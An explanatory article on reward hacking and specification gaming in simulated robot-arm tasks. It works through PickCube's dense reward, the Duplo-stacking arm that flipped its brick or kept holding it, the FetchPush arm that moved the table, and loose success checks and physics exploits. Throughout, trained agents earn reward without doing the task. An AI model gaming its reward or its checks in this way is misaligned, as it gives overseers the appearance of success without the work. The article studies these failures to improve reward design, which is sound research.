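# Reward hacking and specification gaming in simulated robot manipulation, especially on long tasks

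## How a simulated robot arm is trained by reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number, called the reward, and a learning algorithm makes actions followed by more reward more likely. Robotics researchers use this method to teach simulated arms and hands to pick up, stack, insert and assemble objects. Someone has to write the reward, and it is only a stand-in for the job they want done. A trained arm can collect plenty of reward without doing the job. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. On tasks with many steps, an arm may also fail because it never comes across the reward, a problem that looks just as bad on video but needs a different fix.

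### Observation, action and reward

*Demonstrating GPU Parallelized Robot Simulation and Rendering for Generalizable Embodied AI* (Tao, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) presents ManiSkill, an open-source simulator. PickCube is about the simplest manipulation task in ManiSkill. A Franka arm with a two-fingered gripper has to grasp a cube at a random spot on a table and hold it still at a random goal point on or above the table.

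At each step of training, the arm's controller receives an observation of the joint angles and speeds, the gripper's pose (its position and orientation), the goal's position and, in the easiest setting, the cube's exact pose. The controller returns an action, such as changing each joint angle slightly and opening or closing the fingers. The simulator then advances the physics by a fraction of a second and returns a reward and the next observation. One run of these steps is called an episode. In PickCube, an episode ends after 50 steps, and the next one starts with the cube and the goal in new places.

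The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, usually a neural network. Strictly, it gives a probability for each possible action, written $\pi(a|s)$, so the same situation can lead to different attempts. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less. In the notation of McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, training looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

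$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the horizon (the maximum number of steps) and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives at step 50 is worth 0.61 at the start of the episode. The same reward at step 250 is worth 0.08.

In pure reinforcement learning, the policy starts out random and has no demonstrations to copy, so the reward is its only information about what the designer wants. On a single graphics card, Tao and colleagues trained a policy to nearly 100% success on the PickCube task in about a minute. It took about ten minutes when the policy had only a camera image and the robot's own joint readings.

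### One task, two rewards

A success check is the yes-or-no rule by which a benchmark decides that a task is complete. The check in ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube* passes when the cube's centre is within 2.5 cm of the goal and the arm's joints are almost still. A sparse reward pays out only when the check passes:

$$r_{\text{sparse}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the success check passes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

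The general rule in ManiSkill's *mani_skill.envs.sapien_env* also gives −1 for a failure, but PickCube defines no failure condition.

A dense reward pays something at every step for signs of progress. PickCube's is a sum of four terms:

$$r_{\text{dense}} = (1 - \tanh 5d_1) + g + g\,(1 - \tanh 5d_2) + p\,(1 - \tanh 5v)$$

Here $d_1$ is the distance in metres from the gripper to the cube, $d_2$ is the distance from the cube to the goal, and $v$ is the overall speed of the joints. The value of $g$ is 1 while the gripper holds the cube, and $p$ is 1 while the cube is within 2.5 cm of the goal; both are otherwise 0. Each tanh term is 1 when its distance or speed is zero and falls towards 0 as that distance or speed grows. Once the success check passes, a fixed reward of 5 replaces the whole sum. Adding terms like these to guide learning towards the goal is called reward shaping.

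Some values, taking the gripper's centre to coincide with the cube's while it has hold of it:

| Situation | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| Open gripper, 20 cm from the cube | 0 | 0.24 |
| Open gripper, 2 cm from the cube | 0 | 0.90 |
| Cube in the gripper, goal 20 cm away | 0 | 2.24 |
| Cube exactly at the goal, one joint still turning at 0.4 radians per second | 0 | 3.04 |
| Cube at the goal, arm at rest | 1 | 5 |

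The sparse reward is hard to get wrong because it only repeats the success check, but a random policy has almost no chance of earning it. The dense reward guides the policy from the first step by building in guesses about how the task should go (approach, grip, carry, stop), and any of those guesses can make the reward a poor measure of success at the task.

A dense reward can also fail to guide an untrained policy. One example is the pick-and-place task in Fetch, a suite of tasks that OpenAI released with *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018). Its sparse reward is 0 when the box is within 5 cm of the target and −1 otherwise. The dense version, described in the Farama Foundation's *Pick And Place* documentation, is minus the distance from the box to the target. This distance stays constant until the gripper moves the box, so the reward gives an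 untrained policy no signal to approach the box.

Dense rewards are not always better than sparse ones. Plappert and colleagues trained policies with each and found that a standard algorithm, DDPG, typically learned more easily from dense rewards. Sparse rewards worked better when they added hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt as a success at whatever position the object reached. They suggest this is partly because a dense reward biases the policy towards one strategy. For example, rewarding every bit of rotation towards the target discourages a robot hand from first getting a proper grip.

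### What a simulator gives the reward designer

The simulator supplies every quantity in PickCube's dense reward: the exact pose of the cube, the speed of each joint, and whether the fingers grip the cube, which it works out from contact forces. A real laboratory has to estimate all of these from cameras and sensors. According to a comment in the PickCube code, some people infer a grasp on real robots by checking whether the gripper can close fully. Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) note in *Rewarding DINO* that dense rewards usually need privileged information, meaning facts about the state of the world that only a simulation can supply.

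Simulation also makes resets easier. ManiSkill can save the complete state of a scene, return to it later, or start an episode from any state the user supplies. On a real table, a person or machine has to put the cube back thousands of times. Tao and colleagues say the obstacle to training on physical robots is the extensive setup that real-world rewards and resets require.

The policy and the reward can use different information. When ManiSkill supplies camera images as observations, it leaves out the true object poses, but the reward code still reads them. This makes training from images much easier in simulation than on a real robot. The reward can still be wrong, however, because a simulator can measure a cube's height to a fraction of a millimetre even when height is the wrong thing to reward.

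Six sets of simulated tasks recur in this research.

- Fetch has a seven-jointed arm reach, push, slide, and pick and place, with sparse rewards by default; Plappert and colleagues released it together with a set of tasks for a robotic hand.
- Meta-World has 50 tasks for a single Sawyer arm, such as opening doors and pressing buttons; it has had two different sets of dense rewards, as McLean and colleagues document.
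- ManiSkill covers many robots and kinds of task, and runs large numbers of copies of a scene in parallel on one graphics card.
- Franka Kitchen, which Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Relay Policy Learning*, puts an arm in a kitchen with seven household jobs, among them opening a microwave and moving a kettle.
- robomimic pairs recorded human demonstrations with learning code, for arm tasks that range from lifting a cube to hanging a tool on a frame.
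- SoftGym deals in things that change shape, such as cloth, rope and liquids.

### Specification gaming and reward hacking

In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome." In one of their examples, an agent was rewarded for raising the underside of a Lego brick, and it flipped the brick over instead of stacking it. They count the training environment as part of the specification, along with the reward. An agent that exploits a physics bug is therefore also gaming the specification, because the designer wrongly assumed that the physics was sound. They add that such behaviour is a good sign to someone who only wants to test learning algorithms, because the algorithm found a way to earn reward.

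Reward hacking is the case of a trained agent and its reward. The agent trains on a proxy reward, which stands in for the outcome its designers want, and the proxy goes up while the outcome does not improve. Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the idea its first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). Write $J_{\text{proxy}}$ for the expected return under the proxy and $J_{\text{true}}$ for the expected return under a reward that captures the real aim. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

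$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

In words, some change of policy raises the expected proxy return and lowers the expected true return.

This invented example uses PickCube's dense reward as the proxy. The true return is 1 if the episode ends with the cube at rest at the goal and 0 otherwise. Rewards are not discounted, and the goal is 20 cm from the cube's starting position.

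Policy A tries to deliver the cube and succeeds in 40% of episodes. In those episodes, it earns about 0.5 per step for 10 steps of reaching, about 2.5 per step for 10 steps of carrying, and the full 5 per step for the remaining 30, for a total of 180. In the other 60%, it knocks the cube out of reach and earns about 0.2 per step, or 10 in total. Its expected proxy return is therefore 0.4 × 180 + 0.6 × 10 = 78, and its expected true return is 0.4. Policy B takes the same 10 steps to reach the cube, always grips it, and then holds still. Its proxy return is 5 + 40 × 2.24, or about 95, and its true return is 0. This pair of rewards is hackable because moving from A to B raises the proxy return but lowers the true return.

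A policy that delivered the cube every time would earn 180 and beat both. Training might well pass through a policy like B before reaching that one, or it might get stuck. Hackability means only that some policy earns more reward than another while doing the task worse, not that a given training run will switch from the better policy to the worse one.

Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any proxy reward can be hacked, meaning that some change of policy raises the proxy return while lowering the true return. If every stochastic policy is allowed, the only exceptions are when the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is trivial and gives every policy the same return. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Unless two such sums rise in the same direction,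 there is a direction in which one rises and the other falls, and with all policies available, some change of policy goes that way. Non-trivial unhackable pairs of rewards do exist for any finite set of policies, but this offers little reassurance for a neural network, because training can lead it to almost any policy.

Nearly all practical rewards fail this definition, so it cannot separate good ones from bad ones. Experiments are needed to show which ways of raising the proxy reward while lowering the true one training actually finds. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues, who built faulty proxies by hand for nine settings in a range of environments. Optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five of the nine.

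### Two senses of "long horizon"

Researchers call a task long-horizon for two different reasons, and a task can be long in one sense and short in the other.

One way a task can be long is by taking many control steps. A Fetch policy acts 25 times a second, so a 50-step episode lasts two seconds. At double the rate, the same two seconds take 100 steps, and learning gets harder even though the task has not changed. Plappert and colleagues note that performance in continuous control falls to zero as the frequency of actions goes to infinity, because exploration becomes inconsistent and the learning algorithm has to pass information about returns back through more steps.

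The other sense is the number of stages that depend on one another. Gupta and colleagues use the term this way when they contrast their multi-stage kitchen tasks with short-horizon skills such as grasping or opening a door. A higher step limit doesn't necessarily mean more stages. In ManiSkill's *Table-Top 2 Finger Gripper Tasks*, TurnFaucet allows 200 steps for what is essentially one manipulation, while StackCube allows 50 steps for the arm to reach a cube, grasp it, place it on another and let go.

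Tasks also vary in how tightly their stages depend on each other. Farama Foundation's *Franka Kitchen* page lists seven jobs and a limit of 280 steps, with a reward each time a job is finished, but opening the microwave has little effect on the light switch. In ManiSkill's StackPyramid, with a limit of 250 steps, the arm must set a red cube beside a green one and then rest a blue cube across both. A sloppy first placement can ruin the second, many steps later. ManiSkill supplies no dense reward for this task. The hardest tasks for rewards are long in both senses, and dividing a task into its stages helps with both. *DrS* (2024), a method that learns a separate dense reward for each stage, makes use of the fact that each stage has a shorter horizon than the whole task.

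### Telling the failures apart

When a policy fails at its task, it may have exploited the reward or never found out how to earn it. Apparent success may also be false if the success check is poorly written. The training logs can partly distinguish these cases. The evaluation code in ManiSkill's *Setup* guide records each episode's return, whether the success check passed at any point, and whether it passed at the final step.

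Comparing return with success is informative only under a dense reward. Under a sparse reward the two are nearly the same quantity, so a policy can exploit only the success check or the physics behind it. The natural way to judge whether a return is high is to compare it with the return of an episode known to be good. Policy B above never lifts the cube but earns 95, more than half the 180 earned by a clean delivery. When return and success are both low, it helps to know whether any training episode passed the check. If none did, exploration failed, but if some did and the policy still did not improve, the optimisation is more likely at fault.

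Someone has to watch the arm to find a loose success check, because the log records the check's own results. According to its description, PickCube requires the arm to grasp the cube, but its success check does not test for a grasp. About one goal in twelve is within 2.5 cm of the cube's resting height, and the arm could pass the check for those goals by pushing the cube along the table. The choice of metric can loosen a check further. ManiSkill's PushCube requires the cube to be inside the target region but does not limit its speed, so a cube that slides straight through counts as a success if success is measured "at any point" and as a failure if it is measured at the end. ManiSkill describes the "at any point" metric as the one typically reported in work on learning from demonstrations.

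| Return | Success check | A person watching | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Seldom passes | Sees the task undone | The policy exploits the reward |
| Low | Seldom passes | Sees the task undone | Exploration or optimisation failed |
| Usually high | Passes | Would reject the result | The success check is too loose |
| High | Passes | Accepts the result | The policy has learned the task |

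## A worked case: stacking one brick on another

The arm that flipped a Lego brick instead of stacking it comes from an earlier DeepMind study, *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, in which Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up one Duplo brick and stack it on another. The paper reports the flip and two other failures in a single sentence and compares four rewards on the same task, so the reward's effect is unusually easy to see.

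### The arm and the task

The simulation closely matches a real Jaco arm in the researchers' laboratory. The arm has six joints and a hand with three movable fingers, and the policy sets the speed of all nine at every step. Its inputs are the angles and speeds of the joints, the position and orientation of both bricks, and the offset from each brick to the pinch point, which is roughly where the fingertips would meet if the hand closed. Training took two to three times as many steps without the offset between hand and brick. An episode lasts 150 steps of 50 milliseconds, or 7.5 seconds.

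This task is short in control steps, but its stages depend on each other, so an arm that picks the brick up awkwardly may be unable to place it.

Popov and colleagues also trained policies on two halves of the task separately, with a sparse reward for each. In Grasp, both bricks start on the table, and the arm gets a reward of 1 while the first brick is more than 3 cm above the table. In StackInHand, the first brick starts in the gripper, and the arm gets a reward of 1 while that brick sits on the second. Random movement reached each goal often enough for learning to begin.

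How quickly the arm learned from there depended on the algorithm. The starting point was DDPG, which normally updates its neural networks once for every step the arm takes. This version showed no progress on StackInHand after a million steps. With 40 updates per step, the first successful policies appeared after 200,000 steps for StackInHand and 300,000 for Grasp. Both versions used the same reward, so a flat learning curve does not by itself show that the reward is at fault.

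### Four rewards for one job

The full task is much harder to find by chance. Before it earns anything from a sparse reward, a random policy has to reach the brick, grip it, lift it, carry it and line it up. Popov and colleagues therefore compared the sparse reward with three composite rewards, which pay more as the arm completes more of the task. At each step, the richest of them pays

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if brick 1 sits on brick 2} \\ 0.25 + 0.25\,s_2 & \text{if brick 1 is more than 3 cm above the table} \\ 0.125 & \text{if the pinch point is in a box around brick 1} \\ 0.125\,s_1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

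The first line that applies sets the reward. The smooth terms work like those in PickCube's dense reward and have the form $s = 1 - \tanh^2(w d)$, where $d$ is a distance and $w$ sets how steeply the term changes. In $s_1$, $d$ is the distance from the pinch point to the first brick, and in $s_2$, it is the distance from the first brick to its place on top of the second.

The two simpler composite rewards leave out the smooth terms, and the simplest also leaves out the payment for reaching. For every reward, the researchers tuned only the learning rate and trained ten agents from different random initial networks. These are the results when every episode started with both bricks on the table:

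| Reward | Hand at the brick | Brick lifted | Bricks stacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0 | 0 | 1 | No learning |
| Grasp shaping | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | Learned to grasp, very slowly |
| Reach and grasp shaping | 0.125 | 0.25 | 1 | Learned to grasp much sooner, then stalled |
| Full composite shaping | Up to 0.125, rising on approach | 0.25 to 0.5, rising near the target | 1 | Learned the full task |

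The policy receives all of these rewards at every step, not once per stage. A policy that lifted the brick immediately and held it for the whole episode would receive 0.25 × 150 = 37.5, or at most 75 under the full composite reward. Popov and colleagues consider a policy reliable at stacking if its mean return is above 100, which holding the brick can't achieve. Training with the full composite reward produced such policies in under 10 million steps, which they equate to less than ten hours on 16 robots.

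The sparse reward failed because the agents never found it. The stall at grasping is harder to classify because Popov and colleagues do not say whether the stalled agents had ever stacked a brick. If they never had, the problem was exploration, and more guidance towards the second brick was the right fix. If they had stacked a few and gone back to holding, the reward favoured stopping early. In an essay on the weaknesses of deep reinforcement learning, Irpan (2018) argues that reward hacking is the exception, and that policies far more often get stuck in a poor habit because training struck the wrong balance between trying new actions and repeating ones that had already earned reward.

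### A bad grip and a flipped brick

Popov and colleagues encountered the three failures while designing the reward components. They show examples in a video but don't report how often each one occurred.

In one of them, the rewards for reaching and grasping led to a grasp unsuitable for stacking. This happened because any grip that raises the brick above 3 cm earns the same 0.25, even if the brick is at an angle or the fingers are in the way of the brick below. A bad grip reduces the reward only later, when the arm cannot earn the 1 for stacking. To learn to avoid such a grip, the algorithm has to connect the missing reward with how the fingers closed many steps earlier, and it can do so only if other grips have sometimes led to a stack.

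The agent flipped the brick because of a mistake in the grasping reward. Popov and colleagues meant to reward lifting the brick to a height that "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick," but they calculated the reward with "the wrong reference point on the brick." If that point is on the underside, turning the brick over raises the point without any lifting.

The paper does not specify the point, but Irpan writes that the reward for the initial lifting motion depended on the height of the block's bottom face, and that the policy learned to tip the block over. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such cases, credits Irpan but states that the agent earned its reward once the bottom face was above a certain threshold. Both versions are consistent with the paper.

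The better-known version, which Krakovna and colleagues published on DeepMind's website in 2020, differs from the paper in three ways. One is how it describes the reward for height. In the paper, the grasping reward is a flat 0.25 above 3 cm, so extra height earns nothing more. Krakovna and colleagues write that the agent earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face, which sounds as if more height meant more reward. If it did, the agent should have gone on to put the upturned brick on top of the blue one, where its underside would be higher still.

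They also add the condition that the reward applied "when it is not touching the block." The paper's grasping reward has no such condition. It depends on height alone, and its sole purpose was to reward the arm for holding the brick.

The last difference matters most to someone writing a reward. Krakovna and colleagues use the flip to show how hard it is to specify a final outcome. They suggest that a fuller specification would require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. They treat badly designed shaping as a separate cause of specification gaming and illustrate it with a boat-racing game. In the 2017 study, however, the flip was itself a shaping error, because the researchers measured one intermediate stage at the wrong place. They had specified the final outcome correctly. Stacking had its own term, worth 1,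 which compared the positions of the two bricks, and an upturned brick on the table earned none of it.

That makes the flip fairly easy to prevent. *Support2Sim* (2026), which trains simulated arms with dense and sparse rewards, counts a lift as successful only if the arm keeps its grasp and the object's lowest point stays at least 5 cm above its starting support for a second. Turning an object over fails this test because part of the object still rests on the support.

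### Why holding the brick can pay better than stacking it

The remaining failure can occur even when every measurement is correct. Popov and colleagues found an agent that did not stack the bricks because it would lose the grasping reward before gaining the stacking reward. Under the published formula, this gap between rewards occurs if the brick is lowered below 3 cm before it is close enough to its final position to count as stacked.

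A small calculation shows how this gap can make holding the better choice. The numbers below are an illustration and not results from the study. Suppose the arm is holding the brick with $N$ steps left in the episode. If it keeps holding, it earns 0.25 at each step, or $0.25N$ in total. If it tries to stack the brick, it gives up that income for $m$ unpaid steps while it lowers and releases the brick. With probability $p$ the attempt succeeds, and the arm earns 1 at each of the remaining $N - m$ steps. Assume for now that a failed attempt earns nothing, and ignore discounting. Trying to stack has the higher expected return only if

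$$p\,(N - m) > 0.25N, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{0.25N}{N - m}.$$

With $N = 100$ and $m = 10$, the attempt needs a success chance above 25/90, or about 0.28. If holding the brick near the target pays 0.5 per step, as it nearly does under the full composite reward, the required chance is 50/90, or about 0.56. It also climbs as time runs out, because the unpaid steps take up more of what is left:

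| Steps left, with 10 unpaid | Chance needed if holding pays 0.25 | Chance needed if holding pays 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 12 | Stacking never pays | Stacking never pays |

Early in training, an arm that has only just learned to lift a brick will succeed in far fewer than 28% of its attempts to stack it. Holding the brick therefore earns more on average under this reward, so an algorithm that estimates returns correctly will make attempts rarer. The arm then gets less practice at stacking, and its success rate has little chance to rise. A policy that stacked every time would earn 90, compared with 25 for holding, but training may never produce it.

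This is a case of a more general test. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) proposes checking a reward by finding its indifference point, the success chance at which a gamble is worth exactly as much as a safe default. With $G$ for the return, it is the value of $p$ that solves

$$G(\text{default}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1 - p)\,G(\text{failure}).$$

The robot's default is to keep holding the brick, just as a self-driving car's default is to stay parked. For a driving reward, one can calculate how often the car would have to crash before staying parked earned more than driving. In all nine published driving rewards that allowed this calculation, that crash rate was at least as high as the rate for drunk US drivers aged 16 or 17. The paper also considers the objection that a heavy collision penalty can keep a car parked, because the algorithm correctly learns that its current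 policy is not yet good enough to drive. The same objection applies to the brick. Whether a reward encourages the attempt depends on how skilled the policy already is, so a reward that works late in training may block progress at the start.

The term for failure also shows what happens when the arm can pick the brick up again. Let $F$ be the expected return after a failed attempt. The condition becomes

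$$p > \frac{0.25N - F}{N - m - F}.$$

Suppose the arm needs 20 steps to re-grasp the brick after a failed attempt and then holds it until the end. With the same 100 steps left, $F$ is 0.25 × 70 = 17.5, and the required chance falls from 0.28 to about 0.10. If the reward for holding is 0.5 per step throughout, $F$ is 35 and the required chance falls from 0.56 to about 0.27. A second try at stacking can lower the required chance further. If a failed attempt sends the brick out of reach, though, $F$ is zero and the required chances are again 0.28 and 0.56.

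The calculations so far assume that success earns a reward of 1 at every remaining step. Many tasks instead give that reward once and end the episode. The attempt is then worth at most 1, while holding the brick for 100 steps is worth 25. Even an arm certain to succeed would earn more by holding the brick, because holding earns 2.5 in the ten steps that placement takes. If the arm can re-grasp the brick after dropping it, a failed attempt earns 17.5 and a successful one earns 1, so the arm earns more by dropping the brick than by stacking it.

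The obvious fix is to make the final reward much larger. *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models* (2025) sets the reward for finishing to at least ten times the total the agent can collect beforehand, to keep it from stagnating in high-reward states short of the goal. In the example, if the arm could collect at most the 25 for holding, the reward for finishing would be at least 250, and a success chance of 0.1 would be enough to justify an attempt.

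Paying only for improvement looks like another way out, because an arm that merely holds the brick makes no progress. With discounting, it does not quite work. Let $\Phi$ measure progress, and let the reward at each step be the change in $\Phi$. If nothing ends the episode, the discounted sum of these changes is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left(\Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t\right) = -\Phi_0 + (1 - \gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\,\Phi_t,$$

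so every step spent in a state of high progress still adds to the return. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), which builds its rewards from estimates of progress, calls this a "perverse incentive" to stay in such states rather than finish, and avoids it with potential-based shaping, a form of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged.

A designer can also close the gap itself. The dense reward in *Support2Sim* keeps rising through approach, alignment, grasp, lift, transport, release and success, so an arm gains reward by letting go at the right place, whereas the arm in the example loses reward when it lets go.

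The full composite reward was the only one of the four that taught the full task from ordinary starts, even though by this arithmetic it should have made the problem worse, since it doubles what the arm can earn by holding the brick. Its smooth term probably explains this. It raises the chance of success an attempt needs to be worth more than holding, but it also leads the arm to bring the brick close to its target, where even a clumsy movement will sometimes stack it. With the simpler rewards, a lifted brick earned 0.25 wherever the arm held it, and most of those positions were no use for stacking.

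### Starting episodes partway through

Popov and colleagues also tried changing where episodes begin while keeping the reward the same. An arm that starts with the brick in its hand has only the last part of the task left, so random movement has a fair chance of finishing it. Once the policy can finish from that state, earlier states that lead to it also become worth reaching.

In the simpler of the two versions tested, some episodes started with both bricks on the table and others with the first brick already in the gripper. All three composite rewards gave better results with this mix. Even grasp shaping, which had barely taught the arm to grasp, now produced some policies that could do the full task. The reward function had not changed, so the reward for holding the brick cannot have been the only obstacle. The in-hand starts gave the agents experience of the stacking reward and probably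 made them more likely to get it, so the result is consistent with both a failure of exploration and the break-even calculation.

With this mix, the agent still learned nothing from the sparse reward. That is a little surprising, because the same reward had been enough for StackInHand on its own. Presumably the two kinds of start were too far apart, because an arm starting from the table still had to grasp and lift the brick by chance before it reached a state like the in-hand starts.

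The other version also started episodes from the states in between. For each episode, the researchers ran a previously trained controller for a random number of steps, from one up to the number it typically needed to solve the task, and then the learning agent took over. Training episodes lasted only 50 steps, while tests still started from the table and allowed 150. With only the sparse reward, all the agents learned a robust policy within 1 million steps, or less than an hour on 16 simulated robots. That was about a tenth of what the full composite reward had needed from ordinary starts. The incentive to hold the brick also disappeared, because the sparse reward gave no credit for a lifted brick.

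However, the method requires a controller that can already stack bricks. The saving does not account for training that controller, and the result does not show that an arm can learn this task from scratch with a sparse reward. Popov and colleagues suggest that a human demonstrator could replace the controller, which would also make the method usable on a real robot. Later researchers have kept the idea. In *Support2Sim*, 40% of training episodes begin with the hand above the object, already gripping it or holding it over the goal.

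Popov and colleagues tested trained policies from 1,000 random starts on each task. The policies succeeded 99.2% of the time on Grasp, 98.2% on StackInHand and 95.5% on the full task. If the two halves failed independently, the full task would succeed about 97.4% of the time. The shortfall of about two percentage points may come from grasps that left the brick harder to place than the ready-made grips in StackInHand, or from having to do both halves in the same 7.5 seconds. The published stacking check tests only the first brick's position relative to the second, so an arm can pass it without letting go.

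## Other exploits: the wrong object moved, loose success checks and simulator errors

The arm in the stacking study flipped its brick because one reward term measured height at the wrong place. In other manipulation tasks, the reward measures the right object but may not specify how the object should reach its target. The success check may also accept unwanted results, or the simulator may allow movements that are physically impossible. Identifying which part failed is useful mainly for deciding what to fix.

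### The arm that moved the table

In FetchPush, one of the Fetch tasks, an arm has to push a box to a target position on a table. In 2018, a user named Chopra reported that an arm had instead learned to move the table with the box on it. The report is issue 920 on the GitHub page of OpenAI Gym, the software library that then included Fetch.

According to Farama's documentation page *Push*, the sparse reward has the same form as in Fetch's pick-and-place task: it is 0 when $\lVert b - g \rVert < 0.05$ and −1 otherwise. Here $b$ is the position of the box and $g$ is the target, both in metres from a fixed origin in the simulated room. If $t$ is the position of the table and $u$ is the position of the box on it, then $b = t + u$ and the distance is $\lVert t + u - g \rVert$. The reward is therefore a sound measure of pushing only if $t$ is constant. If the table can slide, the robot can earn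 the same reward, sparse or dense, by moving the table instead of pushing the box across it.

Chopra's arm was trained with hindsight experience replay, which may have encouraged the exploit. Any shove to the table also moves the box, and the method relabels the box's new position as the goal, so each shove becomes an example of a successful delivery.

The simplest repair is to fix the table to the floor. Measuring the target from the table instead of the room is not quite equivalent, because the reward would then depend on $u$ alone, and an arm could change $u$ by holding the box still and sliding the table underneath it. Ending the episode whenever the table shifts would block both tricks, but would require choosing another threshold.

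It is unclear whether anyone changed the environment in response. Chopra's report concerned version 0. Farama's published version history covers versions 1 to 4 and lists new physics bindings and two fixes to how episodes reset, but no change to the table or the reward. The reward rule is still the one in the original 2018 report on Fetch. Someone may have anchored the table between versions 0 and 1 without recording the change in the history.

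Plappert and colleagues, who designed the task, had already blocked another shortcut by locking the gripper's fingers so that the arm could not pick the box up. They also noted that the trained arm usually mixes pushing with rolling. Neither rolling the box nor moving the table counts as pushing the box, but their task description presents rolling as normal behaviour, while the moving table appears on a list of exploits.

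A policy can also act on the wrong object when a model judges its success from camera images. *CriticHack* (2026) measured this problem with a drawer task and did not find it under the simulator's own reward.

### Loose success checks

FetchPush can also record a success without any exploit or any movement by the arm, because the box sometimes starts close enough to its target. According to Farama, the box and the target each start within 15 cm of the gripper along both horizontal axes, and the box must be more than 10 cm from the gripper, but no rule keeps the box and the target apart. With positions drawn uniformly from those ranges, the box starts within 5 cm of its target in about 7% of episodes, so an arm that never moves succeeds about 7% of the time. A 7% success rate early in training is therefore no evidence of learning.

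Most benchmarks publish a single success rate, which doesn't show how the robot succeeded. In *ManiSkill-HAB* (Shukla, Tao and Su, 2024), a one-armed mobile robot tidies simulated apartments. The benchmark uses exact scene data from the simulator to log events such as a grasp, a release, or an object entering or leaving the goal region, then applies fixed rules to sort every episode into one type of success or failure.

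The check for the Place skill passes when all of these hold at once:

- The robot has let go of the object, and the object is within 15 cm of the goal.
- The arm and torso are back near their resting pose, and the robot is almost still.
- The collision forces on the robot, added up over the episode, are at most 7,500 newtons.

The check limits the robot's speed but not the object's, and it sets no condition on how the object got there. The event labels show what passed. These are the results for the TidyHouse task in the training apartments, with a separate policy for each object and 1,000 episodes per object:

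| Outcome, % of episodes | All nine objects | Cracker box | Sugar box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released inside the goal region | 26.8 | 27.4 | 6.3 |
| Released outside it and fell in | 25.3 | 1.8 | 34.9 |
| Left the region at least once, then ended inside | 3.6 | 11.3 | 5.1 |
| Passed, but the object later left | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Passed, then exceeded the force limit | 9.8 | 11.2 | 8.0 |
| Never passed | 34.2 | 45.9 | 45.2 |

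The headline success rate is 65.8%, but in well over a third of those successes the robot dropped the object into the goal region instead of placing it there. The rules allow dropping, and objects in the simulation can't break, but Shukla and colleagues consider placing safer. The drop rate varies greatly by object. The sugar box policy dropped its box more than five times as often as it placed it, while the cracker box policy hardly ever dropped its box.

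The textbook example of a loose success check is one that accepts an object merely passing through the goal, but this happened in only 0.3% of episodes here. In 3.6% of episodes, the robot brought the object to the goal and never released it. This resembles the arm that kept holding its brick, although the labels record only what happened, not whether the reward caused it.

Shukla and colleagues addressed dropping by filtering the recorded episodes and training new policies to imitate the selected ones, rather than by changing the success check. For a groceries task, they built one dataset of placements, one of drops and one with equal numbers of each. In the training apartments, the policy trained on placements still dropped the object about once for every three placements, while the one trained on drops made about two drops per placement. The policy trained on the even mixture made 1.7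 drops per placement, which they suggest is probably because opening the gripper is a simpler action to copy than lowering the arm. Filtering therefore changes how often the robot drops the object but does not eliminate dropping. Adding a limit on release height or landing speed to the success check would address the cause, but policies might well succeed less often under the stricter check.

When success is measured can matter even more than the rule used to measure it. When a policy opened fridges in apartments it had not trained in, the check passed at some point in 88.1% of episodes but held at the end in only 37.3%. In nearly all the episodes that account for the difference, the robot opened the door, returned to rest, and then kept colliding with things until it exceeded the force limit. In the training apartments the two figures were 83.4% and 82.2%, so testing there would not have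 revealed the problem. Shukla and colleagues use the "at some point" figure to report results and to choose which version of each policy to keep, because in their long tasks the next skill takes over as soon as the check passes. The end-of-episode figure is more suitable for a robot that has to open a fridge and then wait.

Force limits are also a matter of judgement. When Shukla and colleagues lowered the limit for picking and placing to 1,400 newtons, a figure they took from industrial safety standards, success fell by 5 to 20%, depending on the skill. Even when they removed every force limit and let objects land anywhere on the target surface, no policy completed more than 20% of any full household task. Most of these robots fail under any reasonable check because they cannot do the task.

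### Errors and shortcuts in hand-built physics

A physics engine advances time in small steps, 2 milliseconds each in Fetch. Between steps, two solid bodies can overlap, and the engine then pushes them apart. A deep overlap can produce a much larger force than any real contact, so a policy could in principle learn to jam an object into a surface so that the engine launches it. Simulated friction is also approximate, so a grip that holds in simulation may slip on a real robot. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this kind of exploit with a walking robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

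The best-known example with an arm is less clear-cut. Ecarlat and colleagues (2015) used an evolutionary search to find as many ways as possible for a simulated arm to move a box. The search kept and varied controllers that achieved something new, favoured variety in where the box ended up, and did not penalise rough contact. In one experiment they disabled the gripper, expecting the arm to manage only clumsy shoves. The search found a way to hit the box so that the impact forced the fingers open and wedged the box between them, which let the arm carry it.

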